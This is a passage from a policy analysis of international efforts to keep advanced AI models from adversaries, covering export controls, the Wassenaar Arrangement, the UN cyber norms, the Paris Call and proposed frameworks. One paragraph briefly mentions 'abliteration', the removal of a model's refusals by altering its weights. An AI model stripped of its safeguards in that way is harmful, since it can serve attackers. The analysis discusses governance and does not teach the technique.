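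The United States has acted alone to restrict a related route, the rental of American chips abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using American-designed processors offshore. A data centre that could lose future chips has a reason to check its customers. But American officials can't easily find out who is using a server in Malaysia, whereas the Malaysian authorities can demand the records.

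### Wassenaar and smaller export-control groups

Export controls on models would achieve little if a customer who was refused a model in California could buy an equally good closed one in Paris. Since 1996, governments have coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, then apply the lists through their own laws.

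Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which makes every decision by consensus, so it could veto a control intended to keep frontier models away from its own army. Even proposing such a control would reveal to Moscow which abilities the other members fear most. China, Iran and North Korea aren't members and have no duty to follow the arrangement's control lists. The arrangement also generally exempts technology and software in the public domain, so its controls probably wouldn't cover published model weights.

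The Wassenaar Arrangement's record on software is discouraging. In 2013, its members agreed to control exports of some tools connected with "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the wording could require a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. Members didn't add exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks until 2017. At the lags measured in 2026, free models could have caught up with the frontier several times in those four years.

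Countries that make a sensitive technology have therefore begun to agree on controls among themselves. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after talks with the United States. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers and other items, but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent rules. A year later, the European Commission moved to add similar items to the EU's control list, although the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to them.

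This approach works well for chipmaking machines because only a few countries can build the best ones, but it would work less well for models. A group including the United States, Britain, Canada and France could block lawful transfers of closed weights to Russia, but Russian users could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a group would achieve more by agreeing on how to secure weights and vet cloud customers.

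### The UN's norms for cyberspace

The phrase "responsible state behavior" in H.R. 7058 comes from a UN process. In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should act in cyberspace. On 23 December that year, the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

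The norms concern what a state does with information technology, whether or not the technology includes AI. Several of them bear on AI-aided operations:

| What states should do | Possible breach using AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid intentionally damaging critical infrastructure | Russian intelligence uses a model to stop a port's cranes | The norm covers only acts that also violate international law |
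| Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts | A government ignores a reseller that serves a foreign hacking unit | The government can deny that it knew |
| Seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools | A government lets a company publish a model that builds exploits | A general-purpose model may not count as a malicious tool |
| Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | An agency keeps secret a flaw that its model found in hospital software | Intelligence agencies want some flaws for spying |
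| Respect human rights online | A security bureau uses a model to monitor dissidents | Governments disagree about what surveillance is legitimate |

The norms leave out much of what an assessment of access would cover. Like the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi, they don't forbid distillation by a private company acting on its own, or ordinary espionage, even when it involves stealing a model's weights.

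The UN's norms for state behavior in cyberspace are hard to enforce because no court or inspector decides whether a state has complied. The UN expert group that proposed norms in 2015 warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Russia and China can also veto action by the UN Security Council.

Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then formed their own monitoring team. In October 2025, the team reported that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024. The team lacks the UN's authority, but it restored some of the public reporting that Russia had tried to stop.

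The norms are still useful to governments making an accusation. If Russia used AI to shut down a port, allies could cite a standard that Russia's own expert had accepted. This may not persuade Moscow, but it could help persuade a government in Asia or Africa that distrusts American rules.

### The Paris Call

In late 2026, governments proposed several new agreements specifically on AI. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

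The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers on 9 November as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

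*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The published lists also don't include Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The signers promised to:

- develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks
- publish the non-sensitive results of tests in a standard format
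- share timely information about serious incidents

Developers also promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training. Macron said participants had backed independent public assessments, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The declaration is weaker, committing developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

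These promises would do more to help assessors than to hinder adversaries. Standard test results would make it easier to compare a closed American model with an open-weight alternative, and incident reports could give several countries early warning of the same attack. But the declaration doesn't mention stolen weights, distillation or resellers, and a shutdown mechanism doesn't work on a copy that someone has already downloaded or stolen.

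The signers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's refusals by altering its weights. That could matter because Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is one of them. But the declaration doesn't require the company to take down altered models, and people could share them elsewhere.

### The Manchester Compact and the UN proposal

Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Its four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails, are that people can understand and control AI systems, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". The last phrase comes closest to addressing adversaries' access, but Burnham has not explained who the bad actors are or how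 to keep AI from them. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The G20 includes China and Russia, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, two of the countries in the new chip rule. Its membership gives Britain a chance to reach governments that the Paris Call has not, but makes strict limits less likely. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the talks fail, Britain could lose a year and still have no law.

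UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that lack the means to apply them. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the companies building these systems must also be accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

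Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Guterres also said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, so a framework without the United States and China would miss most of the danger. But the UN can reach countries that smaller groups neglect. Of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Including them matters because a reseller may well choose a country whose officials have little experience with the technology.

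### American opposition

President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. According to press pool reports cited in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". "Robust" could cover strict domestic laws, while "globalist" suggests that Trump objected mainly to international rules. Either version makes American support for a binding UN framework unlikely.

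Trump's speech doesn't rule out narrower cooperation. He named no specific proposal, and neither the Paris Call nor the Manchester Compact would create a world regulator. His administration also restricts AI when it sees a security reason, as it did with the chip rule it issued days before the speech. Other governments may reasonably conclude that Washington mainly objects to restrictions it doesn't control. They could ask it for practical help, such as quick warnings about a proxy network, without asking it to accept global rules.

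### Access for allies

The United States also uses access to its technology to attract partners. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export American AI in packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The order instructs agencies to support selected packages with diplomacy and financing. A country that accepts a package may depend less on Chinese technology, and in return Washington could ask it to check who uses its data centres.

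China makes offers of its own. At the same summit in Shenzhen, President Xi announced $20 million for regional cooperation and new institutions, including some for digital technology. That is little compared with the cost of a large data centre, but Chinese developers also give away their models' weights.

It is unclear how soon allies will get the strongest American models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported uncertainty about whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" under the review framework created by Executive Order 14409. Conner asks whether the framework might even prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has at least some testing access, since its AI Security Institute has published results for Claude Mythos 5. But testing access doesn't protect hospitals or power companies unless their security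 teams, or others working on their behalf, can use the model to find flaws in their systems.

Sudden restrictions make the offer less attractive. A Danish power company that lost access under the June order halfway through checking its software would be left with unrepaired flaws and a reason to look for another supplier. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley supported giving her government a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Buyers want the power to stop a model that harms them and assurance that Washington won't cut off one they need.

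Washington could promise approved allied institutions notice before a restriction, or let them continue defensive work during one. In return, their governments would vet the users and investigate resellers. Every additional institution gives hackers another account to steal, and a company in an allied country can raise suspicions too, as SK Telecom did. A promise of notice would therefore need an exception for individual institutions under serious suspicion.

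### Declarations without limits, coalitions without adversaries

According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The call sets no common limit on dangerous abilities, no deadlines and no penalties.

It is reasonable to delay setting limits, because governments still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a number chosen too early can become outdated as quickly as the threshold of 10^26 operations. But this doesn't excuse the lack of deadlines, since the signers could have promised to publish their first standard test results by June 2027 without first agreeing on what level of danger is unacceptable.

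Macron has suggested making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access. Europe is a large enough market for this penalty to influence Google and Meta, and perhaps Chinese companies that sell hosted models there. It would have little effect on weights that anyone can download, and would probably bring European governments into conflict with Washington, whose help they need to obtain the best closed models.

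The other common criticism is that these coalitions leave out the states they most need to restrain. Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the published lists of Paris signers, and a promise that binds only Norway and Canada doesn't stop a Russian hacker. But including an adversary has a drawback too, since Russia can block any control in Wassenaar. Allies can share evidence, seize a server in Amsterdam or freeze a reseller's bank account without Russia's consent.

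China's absence does more harm than America's, because only Beijing can require Chinese developers to delay an open-weight release. But America's absence also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call themselves, but a company can't share intelligence about a Russian unit or promise that Washington won't interfere with its foreign customers.

The criticism also leaves out the countries through which adversaries get access. None of the five countries in the November chip rule is on the Dutch government's list of Paris signers. Cooperation from Malaysia or Thailand could do more to close resale routes than another European country's signature. The Malaysian and Thai governments would want something in return, such as reliable access to American models and chips.
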